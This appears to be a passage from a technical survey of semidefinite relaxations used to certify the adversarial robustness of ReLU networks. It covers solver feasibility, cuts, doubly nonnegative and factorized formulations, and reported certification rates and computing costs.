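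On the digits, the average $\lambda$ fell from $2.1\times10^{-5}$ at two layers to $1.7\times10^{-6}$ at four, $8.1\times10^{-8}$ at six and $3.5\times10^{-9}$ at eight. The solver finished only 18% of the instances at ten layers, with an average $\lambda$ of $-4.1\times10^{-10}$, and none at 16 layers. Results on the clothing images were similar.

The true value of $\lambda$ cannot be negative, because the matrix of any actual run of the network is feasible and has no negative eigenvalue. The negative averages are therefore numerical errors. They are about as large as the values expected from the trend before ten layers, where $\lambda$ shrank by a factor of 12 to 23 for every two layers added. From about ten layers on, strict feasibility cannot be detected numerically, because an eigenvalue of zero cannot be distinguished from one of $10^{-10}$.

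Ueda and colleagues also tested one instance on each of four networks from earlier verification research, all with 100 units per layer, and concluded that the problem affects all four. This evidence is weaker. Two of the two-layer networks had values of $1.1\times10^{-4}$ and $5.3\times10^{-5}$, above the average for the two-layer networks of width 20, where the solver had little trouble. The other two networks, with two and nine layers, had negative values of $-1.3\times10^{-5}$ and $-1.8\times10^{-4}$, so the ordinary-precision solver's errors were as large as the quantity it was measuring.

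### Removing the limits and other remedies

A second experiment used digits at the full 28 by 28 pixels and ordinary precision, again with 50 instances per depth. An instance counted as solved if the primal and dual values differed by less than $10^{-6}$. The success rates for the 2018 program and two modified versions were:

| Hidden layers | 2018 program | Hidden limits removed | ReLU equations loosened |
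|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 16 | 0% | 66% | 24% |

The 2018 program failed on 144 of the 350 instances, or 41%. Removing the limits on hidden activations solved 127 of these, which accounts for the 88% overall success rate that Ueda and colleagues report for their methods. LayerSDP, a later variant with smaller matrices and the triangle inequalities, did worse than the 2018 program, with success rates of 82% at eight layers and 2% at ten.

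The version with loosened ReLU equations allows each of them an error of up to 0.01. It solves many deep instances, but its bounds are noticeably worse. The three other remedies changed little:

- LeakySDP enlarges the feasible set to include outputs between those of a ReLU and a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01. It solved 82% at eight layers and 4% at ten.
- D-Scale rescales the rows and columns of the matrix by the upper limits of the units. It solved 88% and 8%.
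- W-Scale divides each layer's weights and biases by the length of its shortest row and corrects for this in the last layer. It also solved 88% and 8%. As written, the rule preserves the network's output only if there are no biases, because a bias must also absorb the scaling of earlier layers.

W-Scale removes the short rows, which are harmful according to the eigenvalue theorem, but it did no better than the unscaled program. Short rows are therefore probably not the main reason for the failures.

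The measured eigenvalue also does not fully explain why removing the limits works. On the 5 by 5 images, removing them raised the average $\lambda$ at eight layers to $1.6\times10^{-8}$, only three to four times its previous value, and at 12 and 16 layers the average was again slightly negative. Yet the solver succeeded on every 12-layer instance with full-size images. The two experiments differ in image size and precision, but the solver may also have succeeded because there were fewer constraints.

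Facial reduction is the standard remedy for a semidefinite program that is not strictly feasible. It reformulates the program over a smaller matrix so that a positive definite solution exists. Deleting a unit known to be inactive is a simple case. The general procedure requires solving further semidefinite programs, which may have their own numerical problems, and Ueda and colleagues did not try it.

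### Do the hidden limits matter?

Ueda and colleagues conclude that bounds on hidden activations bring little benefit and harm feasibility, and that researchers carried them over from linear programming without good reason. Raghunathan and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2018. Without the quadratic constraints on intermediate layers, their relaxation left over 90% of the test images uncertified. The only network they tested that has intermediate layers is the digit classifier, for which the full relaxation left 18% uncertified at $\epsilon=0.1$.

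| | Raghunathan and colleagues | Ueda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3, with 200, 100 and 50 units | 2 to 16, with 20 units each |
| Source of limits | Interval arithmetic | α-CROWN |
| Measure | Share of images not certified | Average difference in optimal value |
| Compared with | The same program with limits | LayerSDP |
| Instances | Test images | Only those on which all methods converged |

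The main limitation of the comparison of bounds is that it covers almost only networks with up to eight layers, because LayerSDP solved only one of the 50 instances at ten layers and none at 12 or 16. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence about the depths at which the program can be solved only if the limits are removed.

The measures are also hard to compare. An average loss of 0.1 does not affect certification if the margins are near $-5$, but determines it if they are near $-0.05$. Ueda and colleagues do not state the radius $\epsilon$ of their tests or how many instances each version certified.

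Both findings may be correct for the networks tested. A weighted sum over 200 units can combine 200 perpendicular components, so the limits may matter more in wide layers than in layers of 20 units. The 2018 network was also trained to resist attacks, which may affect how far its units can vary. Neither paper separates the effects of width and training.

A decisive test would be to solve the semidefinite program with and without bounds on the hidden activations, using the same images, radii and networks, including the 2018 classifier, and count the images certified each way. The test should vary width and depth separately, and compute the bounds with both interval arithmetic and α-CROWN. For deep networks, it should compare the best valid dual bounds reached in a fixed time, so that instances where a solver fails to converge still count.

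The disagreement also affects how to read the significant gaps that *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reports for the standard semidefinite relaxation. The quadratic program displayed in the paper bounds only the inputs. If the baseline follows that program, adding bounds on hidden activations might close part of those gaps.

### Certificates without strict feasibility

A certificate remains valid when strict feasibility is lost. The identity behind a dual point requires only that every actual run of the network satisfies the constraints, which is true whether or not a positive definite $P$ is feasible.

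Suppose that a unit's weighted sum ranges from $-3$ to $-1$, so that its output $z$ has limits 0 and 0, and let $z$ be the quantity to bound. The limit requires $-z^2\ge0$. Giving it a multiplier $\eta>0$ proves

$$\frac1{4\eta}-z=\eta\Big(z-\frac1{2\eta}\Big)^2+\eta\,(0-z^2).$$

For values the network computes, the last term is zero, so $z\le1/(4\eta)$. Setting $\eta=25$ proves $z\le0.01$, and $\eta=2{,}500$ proves $z\le0.0001$. No finite multipliers prove the exact bound $z\le0$, so a solver can only approach it by increasing $\eta$ without limit. But if the margin were $z-0.05$, any $\eta$ above 5 would make its upper bound negative.

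In general, the relaxation and its dual have the same optimal value even without strict feasibility, as shown earlier, so whenever the Shor bound is negative, some finite multipliers prove a negative bound. These multipliers may be too large for a solver to find reliably. Salman and colleagues describe a related case in their framework of layer-wise convex relaxations. If the limits fix a unit's weighted sum at $-1$, its lower and upper relaxations coincide and Slater's condition fails, but they use Lipschitz continuity to prove that strong duality still holds.

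The success rates that Ueda and colleagues report therefore measure how often a solver reaches a gap below $10^{-6}$, not how often it could certify an image. A run that stops with a larger gap may already have a dual point that proves a negative margin, though a slightly negative eigenvalue may have to be repaired first. A verifier can still use the activation bounds for this repair after removing them from the semidefinite program.

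## The constraints that the lifting leaves out

Activation bounds limit how far a Gram vector can lean away from $e$, but they don't remove the reason it can lean at all. A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, and the relaxation imposes each ReLU condition on the sum instead of on each term. Brown and colleagues explain the relaxation gap in this way. For one hidden layer, write

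$$P=\sum_k p_kp_k^\top,\qquad p_k=\xi_k\begin{pmatrix}1\\x^{(k)}\\z^{(k)}\end{pmatrix},\qquad\sum_k\xi_k^2=1.$$

They call the vectors $p_k$ factors. Each factor describes a candidate run of the network, with input $x^{(k)}$, outputs $z^{(k)}$ and weight $\xi_k^2$. Every entry of $P$ is a weighted average over these runs. In the probabilistic reading, the weights are the probabilities of the runs.

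Let $v=z-a$ be the negative part of a unit's weighted sum $a$, so that a true ReLU satisfies $z\ge0$, $v\ge0$ and $zv=0$. The Shor optimum of the two-neuron network has two factors of equal weight:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $v_1$ | $z_1v_1$ | $z_2$ | $v_2$ | $z_2v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1 | 1 | 1.707 | $-0.293$ | $-0.5$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Other factor | 1 | $-1$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1.707 | $-0.293$ | $-0.5$ |
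| Average | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 0.207 | 0 | 1.207 | 0.207 | 0 |

In each factor, one unit has a negative $v$, so it outputs less than its weighted sum. The relaxation allows this because the average of $v$ is positive and the two errors in $zv$ cancel.

### An exact program with nonnegative factors

The errors could not cancel if $z$ and $v$ were nonnegative in every factor. A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of terms $pp^\top$, where each vector $p$ has only nonnegative entries. Brown and colleagues use such matrices to rewrite the margin problem exactly as a convex program.

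They first express everything through nonnegative variables. The vector $\lambda$ holds $z$ and $v$ for every unit, a positive and a negative part for every input, and a slack variable for every input limit. For example, $x_j\le u_j$ becomes $x_j+s_j=u_j$ with $s_j\ge0$. The layers and the input limits are then linear equations $h_i^\top\lambda=\beta_i$. With $\Lambda$ standing for $\lambda\lambda^\top$ and $c$ for the output weights, the program is

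$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\lambda,\Lambda}\quad&c^\top\lambda\\
\text{subject to}\quad&h_i^\top\lambda=\beta_i,\qquad h_i^\top\Lambda h_i=\beta_i^2\qquad\text{for every linear equation } i,\\
&\Lambda[z_jv_j]=0\qquad\text{for every unit } j\text{, and likewise for the two parts of each input},\\
&\begin{pmatrix}1&\lambda^\top\\\lambda&\Lambda\end{pmatrix}\ \text{completely positive}.
\end{aligned}$$

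Each linear equation appears together with its square, and the pair forces every factor to obey the equation. To see this, let a factor have first entry $\xi_k$ and remaining entries $\lambda_k$. Then

$$\sum_k\big(h^\top\lambda_k-\beta\xi_k\big)^2=h^\top\Lambda h-2\beta\,h^\top\lambda+\beta^2=\beta^2-2\beta^2+\beta^2=0,$$

so $h^\top\lambda_k=\beta\xi_k$ for every $k$. The linear equation alone would fix only the average. (Brown and colleagues prove the same result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)

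The ReLU conditions follow from nonnegativity. The entry $\Lambda[z_jv_j]$ is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so it can be zero only if every product is zero. If $\xi_k>0$, dividing the factor by $\xi_k$ therefore gives an actual run of the network on a permitted input. If $\xi_k=0$, the right sides of the factor's equations are zero, and only the zero vector satisfies them because the input set is bounded. For a network of any depth, every feasible matrix is thus an average of actual runs, and its objective cannot exceed the largest margin.

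The program is convex but no easier to solve than the original problem. Brown and colleagues observe that all of the difficulty is now in the complete positivity constraint.

### What double nonnegativity keeps

A tractable relaxation requires only that the matrix be doubly nonnegative, meaning positive semidefinite with every entry nonnegative. Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows but fails in general. The doubly nonnegative relaxation is the loosest in Pablo Parrilo's sequence of semidefinite programs, which approximate complete positivity more closely as they grow larger.

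The linear equations between layers still hold in every factor after this step, because the argument about paired equations uses only positive semidefiniteness. Exactness fails because an individual factor may now violate the inequalities. It may have a negative slack, which puts its input outside the box, or a negative $z$ or $v$. The relaxation guarantees only that these quantities and all their pairwise products are nonnegative on average.

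An optimal matrix can still have nonnegative factors, and then there is no gap, whatever its rank. In one example, Brown and colleagues in effect maximize $|x_1|+|x_2|$ over the box $[-1,1]^2$, where all four corners are optimal. The solver's matrix splits into four nonnegative factors, one for each corner, and its objective value of 2.0002 matches the true maximum of 2 up to numerical error. Brown and colleagues suggest looking for such a factorization as a certificate that the bound is exact.

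### The missing products of two neurons

In the two-neuron network, $v_1=z_1-x_1-x_2$ and $v_2=z_2-x_1+x_2$ are never negative, so neither is their product. At the Shor optimum, however, the entry for $v_1v_2$ is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt2}2\approx-0.207.$$

Adding the constraint $v_1v_2\ge0$ to the Shor relaxation excludes this matrix. The new bound follows from the Gram vectors $\vec s=\vec z_1+\vec z_2$ and $\vec d=\vec z_1-\vec z_2$. Combining the new constraint with the two ReLU equations gives

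$$\|\vec s\|^2\le4\|\vec x_1\|^2-4\|\vec x_2\|^2+8\,\vec x_2\cdot\vec d-3\|\vec d\|^2\le4\|\vec x_1\|^2+\tfrac43\|\vec x_2\|^2\le\tfrac{16}3,$$

where the middle step completes the square in $\vec d$. Hence $z_1+z_2\le4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$, and a feasible matrix attains this value. One product therefore removes about a quarter of the gap between 2.414 and the true maximum of 2.

The doubly nonnegative relaxation imposes all such products, including those with the input slacks $1\pm x_j$. It lowers the bound to $\sqrt{10}-1\approx2.162$. With $e=(1,0,0)$, the Gram vectors

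$$\vec x_1=(0.897,\,0.441,\,0),\qquad\vec x_2=(0,\,0,\,1),\qquad\vec z_{1,2}=(1.081,\,0.221,\,\pm0.816)$$

attain it, and all the required inner products are nonnegative. The proof that no feasible matrix does better is again an identity. With $\kappa=2/\sqrt{10}$,

$$\begin{aligned}
2\kappa\,(\sqrt{10}-1-z_1-z_2)={}&(z_1+z_2-x_1-2\kappa)^2+\big(v_1-v_2+(1-\kappa)x_2\big)^2\\
&+(1-x_1^2)+(1-\kappa)^2(1-x_2^2)\\
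&+2\kappa\,\big[v_1(1+x_2)+v_2(1-x_2)\big]-2\,(z_1v_1+z_2v_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Brown and colleagues split the inputs into positive and negative parts. The split doesn't change the value, because the parts $\tfrac12(1\pm x_j)$ extend this matrix to a feasible one.

The remaining gap of 0.162 shows that double nonnegativity can fail to be exact even for two neurons. But the tighter bound can still determine whether robustness is certified. If the true class always scores 2.2, the network is robust, but the Shor relaxation can't certify it. Adding $v_1v_2\ge0$ lowers the bound on the margin only to 0.109, which is still positive. The doubly nonnegative relaxation certifies the network because its bound is negative, at about $-0.038$.

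### Removing constraints one at a time

Brown and colleagues tested 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and one output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between $-1$ and 1, let each input range from $-1$ to 0.1, and computed the true optimum by integer programming. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact.

Dropping the nonnegativity of $\Lambda$ raised the relative error to between 243 and 51,000. Dropping the squares of the layer equations gave errors between 63 and 40,000. Without these squares, no constraint links the products in one layer to those in the next. Dropping the linear input equations had the smallest effect and sometimes left the relaxation exact.

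Published relaxations that omit some of these constraints did far better than the stripped-down programs because they add activation bounds. DeepSDP and LayerSDP were sometimes exact on these networks, but the 2018 program never was. Each of the three still had a median gap orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

Brown and colleagues rewrite the 2018 program with $v$ as a separate variable and leave out the squared layer equations. Together, these changes loosen the relaxation, although they call the two versions equivalent. For one neuron with limits $\pm1$ and input 0, the original allows outputs up to 0.5, whereas the rewritten version allows any output below 1. If the experimental comparison used the rewritten version, it overstates the 2018 program's gap.

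### Triangle cuts

The 2018 program can be looser than the triangle relaxation for a single unit, and the obvious remedy is to add the triangle's upper edge. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues did this in 2021 in LayerSDP. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, state the constraint for a unit whose weighted sum $a$ lies between $l$ and $u$. It reads

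$$P[z]\le\frac{u\,(P[a]-l)}{u-l}\ \text{ if } l<0<u,\qquad P[z]\le P[a]\ \text{ if } l\ge0.$$

For a single unit, the cut excludes the outputs between the triangle's edge and Shor's curve. If $l\ge0$, it restores the equation $z=a$. The cut doesn't change the bound of 2.414 for the two-neuron network, because both outputs are 1.207 at the Shor optimum and the triangle allows values up to 1.5.

Brown and colleagues point out that the cut can also exclude a matrix whose factors all obey the ReLU. Suppose the limits on $a$ are $\pm1$, but two equally weighted factors have $a=2$ and $a=-2$. Their correct outputs are 2 and 0, which average 1, but the cut allows at most 0.5 at the average input of 0. Excluding this matrix is legitimate because neither value of $a$ can occur.

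The doubly nonnegative relaxation already contains the triangle cut if it includes slacks for the unit's limits. The products $z(u-a)\ge0$ and $v(a-l)\ge0$, together with $zv=0$, give $\|\vec z\|^2\le u\,(e\cdot\vec z)$ and $\|\vec v\|^2\le-l\,(e\cdot\vec v)$. Since $\vec z$ and $\vec v$ are perpendicular and $e$ has length 1,

$$\frac{e\cdot\vec z}{u}+\frac{e\cdot\vec v}{-l}\ \le\ \frac{(e\cdot\vec z)^2}{\|\vec z\|^2}+\frac{(e\cdot\vec v)^2}{\|\vec v\|^2}\ \le\ 1,$$

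and substituting $v=z-a$ turns this into the triangle's upper edge. In the first hidden layer, the input slacks are enough if the limits come from interval arithmetic, because $u-a$ and $a-l$ are then nonnegative combinations of those slacks.

LayerSDP also replaces the single matrix with one smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, and neighbouring matrices must agree on the layer they share. According to Lan and colleagues, this change alone does not change the 2018 program's bound. They compared LayerSDP with the 2018 program on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table gives the percentage of images certified and the percentage that withstood an attack, which is an upper limit on what any verifier can certify.

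| Network | Attack's limit | 2018 program | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on attacked images | 94 | 82 | 91 |
| Digits, trained with a linear-programming bound | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Digits, trained with a semidefinite bound | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| Digits, 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 91 | 52 | 75 |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers of 100 units | 86 | 22 | 35 |
| Digits, 5 hidden layers of 200 units | 96 | 76 | 92 |
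| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2 hidden layers of 20 units | 20 | 16 | 17 |

The largest gain is 23 percentage points. In theory, the two bounds should differ only because of the triangle cuts, but Lan and colleagues don't state whether both programs used the same activation bounds. Solver failures may also have lowered some scores.

### Products of linear constraints

Multiplying two valid linear inequalities gives a valid quadratic one, and replacing its products by entries of $P$ makes it linear again. This is the reformulation-linearization technique. The constraint $v_1v_2\ge0$ is an example. For any two constraints $h_1^\top x\le\beta_1$ and $h_2^\top x\le\beta_2$, the cut reads

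$$\beta_1\beta_2-\beta_1h_2^\top x-\beta_2h_1^\top x+h_1^\top Xh_2\ge0.$$

It excludes matrices in which the two slacks are nonnegative on average but their product isn't.

*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* claims that this technique cannot reduce the gap. However, its proof considers only the product of $v_i$ with itself, which is never negative because it is a diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix. Products of different units can reduce the gap, as the drop from 2.414 to 2.309 in the two-neuron network shows.

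The choice of products also matters. For pairs of units, DeepSDP uses constraints equivalent to $z_1v_2+z_2v_1\ge0$. This sum is 1 at the Shor optimum, so the constraint does not exclude that optimum. Brown and colleagues split the constraint into two, $z_1v_2\ge0$ and $z_2v_1\ge0$. Both hold in the exact problem, but after lifting, the sum can be nonnegative while one of its terms is negative. Their version of DeepSDP may therefore be tighter than the original.

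A network with $n$ units has on the order of $n^2$ such products, so adding all of them takes a lot of computation. Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, add them to a layered program step by step. On digit classifiers with about 1,000 units, the share of certified cases rose from 35% with earlier methods to 70%. With about 10,000 units, it rose from 0% to 82%.

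Brown and colleagues prove that the doubly nonnegative relaxation makes the cuts formed by multiplying pairs of linear inequalities unnecessary. If each inequality is written as an equation with a slack variable, and the relaxation includes both that equation and its square, then the product of two inequalities equals the matrix entry for the product of their slacks, which the relaxation already requires to be nonnegative.

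### Nonconvex cuts

The relaxation weakens $X=xx^\top$ to $X-xx^\top\succeq0$. The part it drops, $X-xx^\top\preceq0$, requires for every vector $\varphi$ that

$$T\le t^2,\qquad\text{where } t=\varphi^\top x\ \text{ and }\ T=\varphi^\top X\varphi.$$

In the probabilistic reading, $T-t^2$ is the variance of $\varphi^\top\xi$, so the condition requires $\xi$ to have zero variance in the direction $\varphi$. The condition isn't convex, so it can't be added directly to a semidefinite program.

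*A Sequential Framework* approximates it with secants. The method bounds $t$ by an interval and divides the interval into equal pieces. On a piece from $\tau_q$ to $\tau_{q+1}$, it replaces the parabola by the line through its endpoints:

$$T\le(\tau_q+\tau_{q+1})\,t-\tau_q\tau_{q+1}.$$

The inequality for each piece has the same form as a quadratic limit on an input, but over a shorter interval. Every true run satisfies the inequality for the piece that contains its $t$. A linear program then searches for a single linear inequality that the current solution violates but that holds on all pieces, given the relaxation's other linear constraints. If one exists, the method adds it and solves the semidefinite program again.

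The directions $\varphi$ are the eigenvectors of $X-xx^\top$ with the largest spread at the current solution. At the Shor optimum of the two-neuron network, the only such direction gives $t=2x_2+z_1-z_2$, with $t=0$ and $T=9$. On the true network, $t$ lies between $-4$ and 4, and a single secant over this interval allows $T$ to be as large as 16 at $t=0$. If the interval is split at 0, the secant on each piece requires $T\le0$ at $t=0$. The split doesn't guarantee a useful cut, because an average of points from the two pieces might equal the current solution.

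The bound never gets worse from one round to the next, and it converges to the true maximum as the numbers of pieces and rounds go to infinity. The worst-case cost is exponential. The tests used classifiers for the Iris data, which describe flowers by four measurements, and allowed ten rounds:

| Hidden layers | Pieces | Certified without cuts | Certified with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
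| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the plots show only five inputs per setting, so 80% may mean four out of five. The final matrices were also far from rank one. With 15 layers and 20 pieces, the total variance $\operatorname{tr}(X)-\|x\|^2$ still averaged 70, down from 514, yet all the inputs were certified.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio choose the directions in advance. The quadratic part of a unit's ReLU equation, $z^2-z\,w^\top x$, has exactly one negative eigenvalue if $w\ne0$, and the corresponding direction gives

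$$t=w^\top x+\big(\sqrt{1+\|w\|^2}-1\big)\,z.$$

The averaged equation allows an output that is too large only if there is spread in the direction measured by $t$, so the relaxation is exact if $T=t^2$ for every unit. The method therefore bounds $T$ from above with one secant of $t^2$ for each unit. It then branches by halving the interval of $t$ for the unit whose violation $T-t^2$, weighted by the eigenvalue, is largest.

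Before any branching, the two-neuron optimum already satisfies these secants, because its spread $T-t^2$ is about 1.87 for each unit and the secant allows about 6.14. In the tests on 100 images, secants and branching together raised the share certified by LayerSDP from 75% to 80% with five hidden layers of 100 units, and from 35% to 47% with eight. On the other five networks, they added at most one percentage point. These results don't separate the effect of the secants from that of branching. The product-cut results for about 1,000 units also start at 35%. If both results come from the same network, the product cuts helped considerably more than secants and branching did.

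### The doubly nonnegative relaxation at rank two

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, try to solve the doubly nonnegative relaxation without storing a full matrix variable. They use Burer–Monteiro factorization, writing the $n\times n$ matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns and therefore $2n$ unknowns. They also require every entry of $YY^\top$ to be nonnegative. $YY^\top$ is automatically positive semidefinite, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

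The result is a feasible matrix, which cannot prove safety without suitable multipliers. For many factorized problems, the multipliers at a solution are unique, so one can compute them and test whether the dual matrix $S$ is positive semidefinite. Here many nonnegativity constraints are active, and many choices of multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions. The multipliers that the solver returns may fail the test even when others would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all of these choices for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. If this maximum is nonnegative, the solution is certified.

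This certificate is essential because the factorized problem isn't a relaxation at rank two. The rows of $Y$ are then vectors in a plane with nonnegative inner products, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart. A single rotation can therefore move all the rows into the nonnegative quadrant, so $YY^\top$ is completely positive. Every feasible $YY^\top$ is thus an average of true runs, and its value can't exceed the true maximum. For the two-neuron network, the method can reach at most 2, while the doubly nonnegative bound is 2.162, so no certificate exists.

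Zhang and colleagues tested random networks generated in the same way as those of Brown and colleagues. On 100 networks with one hidden layer of ten units, the factorized method matched the exact optimum in 95% of cases, and the certificate confirmed each match. They also varied the width of a single hidden layer and the number of hidden layers with four units each, using 100 networks per setting. The method reached the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. Matching the exact optimum shows only that the local search found a worst-case input. The evidence that the relaxation itself is tight comes from the certificates and the finding that the relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

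No suboptimal solution passed the certificate test. In 0.075% of the cases, the value matched the exact optimum but the solver ran out of time before it found suitable multipliers.

The scaling test used networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ units, all weights equal to 1, no biases and a single permitted input. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at $k=11$, and the factorized method's time grew much more slowly. But with only one input there is nothing to search for, and finding the multipliers still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work how to find the multipliers faster and whether the relaxation remains exact on larger, trained networks.

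## Measured certificates and computing cost

Raghunathan and colleagues introduced the relaxation in 2018 and tested it on three classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. This was a hard test because none of the networks had been trained for the new relaxation, and earlier certificates had worked only on networks trained for them.

Two of the networks, Grad-NN and LP-NN, have one hidden layer of 500 units. Grad-NN was trained to keep an earlier semidefinite bound on its gradient small, and LP-NN was trained to keep a linear-programming bound small. The third, PGD-NN, is the digit classifier with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units. It was trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the input step by step along the gradient and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. The attack took 40 steps and had a radius of 0.3, three times the radius in the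 test.

The test allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 and used the same 1,000 random images for every method. The first row gives the share of images that the attack caused the network to misclassify, and the other rows give the share that each method failed to certify.

| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack succeeds | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
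| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The linear program and the gradient bound each give useful results only on the network trained for them, and even on that network the semidefinite program certifies more images. The tightness of the linear program's bound depends on how many hidden units can switch between active and inactive within the box, because the triangle relaxation is exact for the others. For a typical input, 20% of the hidden units can switch in LP-NN and 75% in Grad-NN.

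In concurrent work, Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake tried exact verification by mixed-integer programming. On Grad-NN, their method left 30% of the images uncertified, while the relaxation left 20%. An exact method that ran to completion would decide every image, so some of their searches probably stopped early. Their method left 4.4% and 7.2% uncertified on convolutional counterparts of LP-NN and PGD-NN, and Raghunathan and colleagues attribute these lower figures to the architecture.

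### Images that neither method decides

The images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked make up 5% of the total for Grad-NN, 2% for LP-NN and 9% for PGD-NN. For each of these images, either a stronger attack would succeed, or the network is robust and the relaxation is too loose to prove it.

Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close the attack came to succeeding. At the input it found, the margin of the best wrong class averaged $-1.2$ for uncertified images and $-4.5$ for certified ones. Many uncertified images had margins close to zero, and they suggest that a stronger attack might succeed on these images.

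But a loose relaxation would produce the same pattern. Suppose the attack always found the true maximum and the relaxation gap was 2 for every image. An image with a margin of $-1.2$ would get a bound of 0.8 and remain uncertified, while an image with a margin of $-4.5$ would get a bound of $-2.5$ and be certified. No attack could succeed on either image. The margins show that the uncertified images are closer to being misclassified, but not whether an attack could succeed on them.

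Later results on PGD-NN suggest that looseness was the main cause. Dathathri and colleagues certified 91.0% of 500 test images on this network, while 93.4% withstood the attack, leaving only 2.4% undecided. They attribute this result to tighter activation bounds from CROWN, the forerunner of α-CROWN. LayerSDP, which adds triangle cuts, also certified 91% of 100 images.

The undecided share also fell on the other two networks, to 1.2% for Grad-NN and 1.0% for LP-NN. Part of the change may come from the different test images. Tighter bounds on the weighted sums cannot explain it, because interval arithmetic is already exact for a first hidden layer.

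### The earlier bound on the gradient

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded how fast the margin can change instead of relaxing the activations. Let $f(x)=c^\top\max(Wx,0)$ be the margin of a network with one hidden layer. Moving in a straight line from the clean input $\bar x$ to any other input in the box changes each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, so the margin can grow by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient in the box.

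The gradient at $x$ is $W^\top\operatorname{diag}(c)\,s$, where $s_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it is not. The derivation then lets $s$ be any vector with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not some input produces it. A second vector $t$ with entries between $-1$ and 1 supplies the signs for the sum of absolute values:

$$f(x)\le f(\bar x)+\epsilon\,\max_{s,\,t}\ \sum_{i,j}c_i\,W_{ij}\,s_i\,t_j.$$

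This maximization is still nonconvex and resembles the maximum cut problem. Substituting $s=\tfrac12(\mathbf 1+r)$, with the entries of $r$ between $-1$ and 1, and relaxing the products of $(1,t,r)$ gives

$$f(x)\le f(\bar x)+\frac\epsilon4\max_{P\succeq0,\ \operatorname{diag}(P)\le1}\operatorname{tr}(MP),\qquad
M=\begin{pmatrix}0&(W^\top c)^\top&0\\W^\top c&0&W^\top\operatorname{diag}(c)\\0&\operatorname{diag}(c)W&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

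(The paper prints the linear term in the block for $r$ instead of the block for $t$. Taken literally, that matrix gives a bound of 1 for the single unit $\max(x_1-x_2,0)$ on the box $[-1,1]^2$, where the true maximum is 2.)

Both bounds come from lifting a quadratic problem, but the 2018 relaxation lifts the activations and this one lifts the switching pattern. The maximum over $P$ doesn't depend on the clean input, so it has to allow for gradients that never occur near a given image. The two-neuron network shows the effect. The table bounds $z_1+z_2$ over a box that extends by 1 in each direction from the clean input:

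| Clean input | True maximum | Shor relaxation | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-3,0)$ | 0 | 0.333 | 2.414 |
| $(0,0)$ | 2 | 2.414 | 2.414 |
| $(3,0)$ | 8 | 8.123 | 8.414 |

At $(0,0)$ the two bounds happen to be equal. At $(-3,0)$ both units are inactive throughout the box, so the gradient is zero there, but the gradient bound still adds $1+\sqrt2$ to the clean value.

The method also applies only to networks with one hidden layer. With a second layer, the gradient contains the product of two switching patterns, and multiplying by $t$ gives an expression of degree three, which cannot be written directly in a quadratic program.

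One semidefinite program per pair of classes covers every image. In the earlier paper, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 10 minutes for each of the 45 pairs, or around 8 hours per network. Certifying an image afterwards takes little more computation than running the network on it. They also trained a network by minimizing the bound's dual, an eigenvalue problem, together with the classification error. That network misclassified 4.2% of clean test images, and its certificate guaranteed that no attack of radius 0.1 could raise the error above 35%.

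That guarantee depended on how the network was trained. On a network with the same architecture but ordinary adversarial training, the attack caused an error of 11%, while the certificate's bound on the error was far higher. The later relaxation lowered the bound for Grad-NN from 35% to 20% without changing the network.

### Matrix size, memory and time

For PGD-NN, the lifted matrix has order 1,135. The semidefinite computation took about 25 minutes per example on average, and the linear one about 5, on a four-core processor with the commercial solver MOSEK. At that rate, the semidefinite computation would take about 17 days for 1,000 images on one such machine.

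The matrix's 644,680 distinct entries fit into about 5 megabytes. Most of the memory and time goes to the linear system that an interior-point method solves at every step. According to Dathathri and colleagues, memory grows as $n^4$ and time as $n^6$, where $n$ is the number of activations. They estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Chiu and colleagues instead describe the running time of semidefinite verifiers as roughly cubic.

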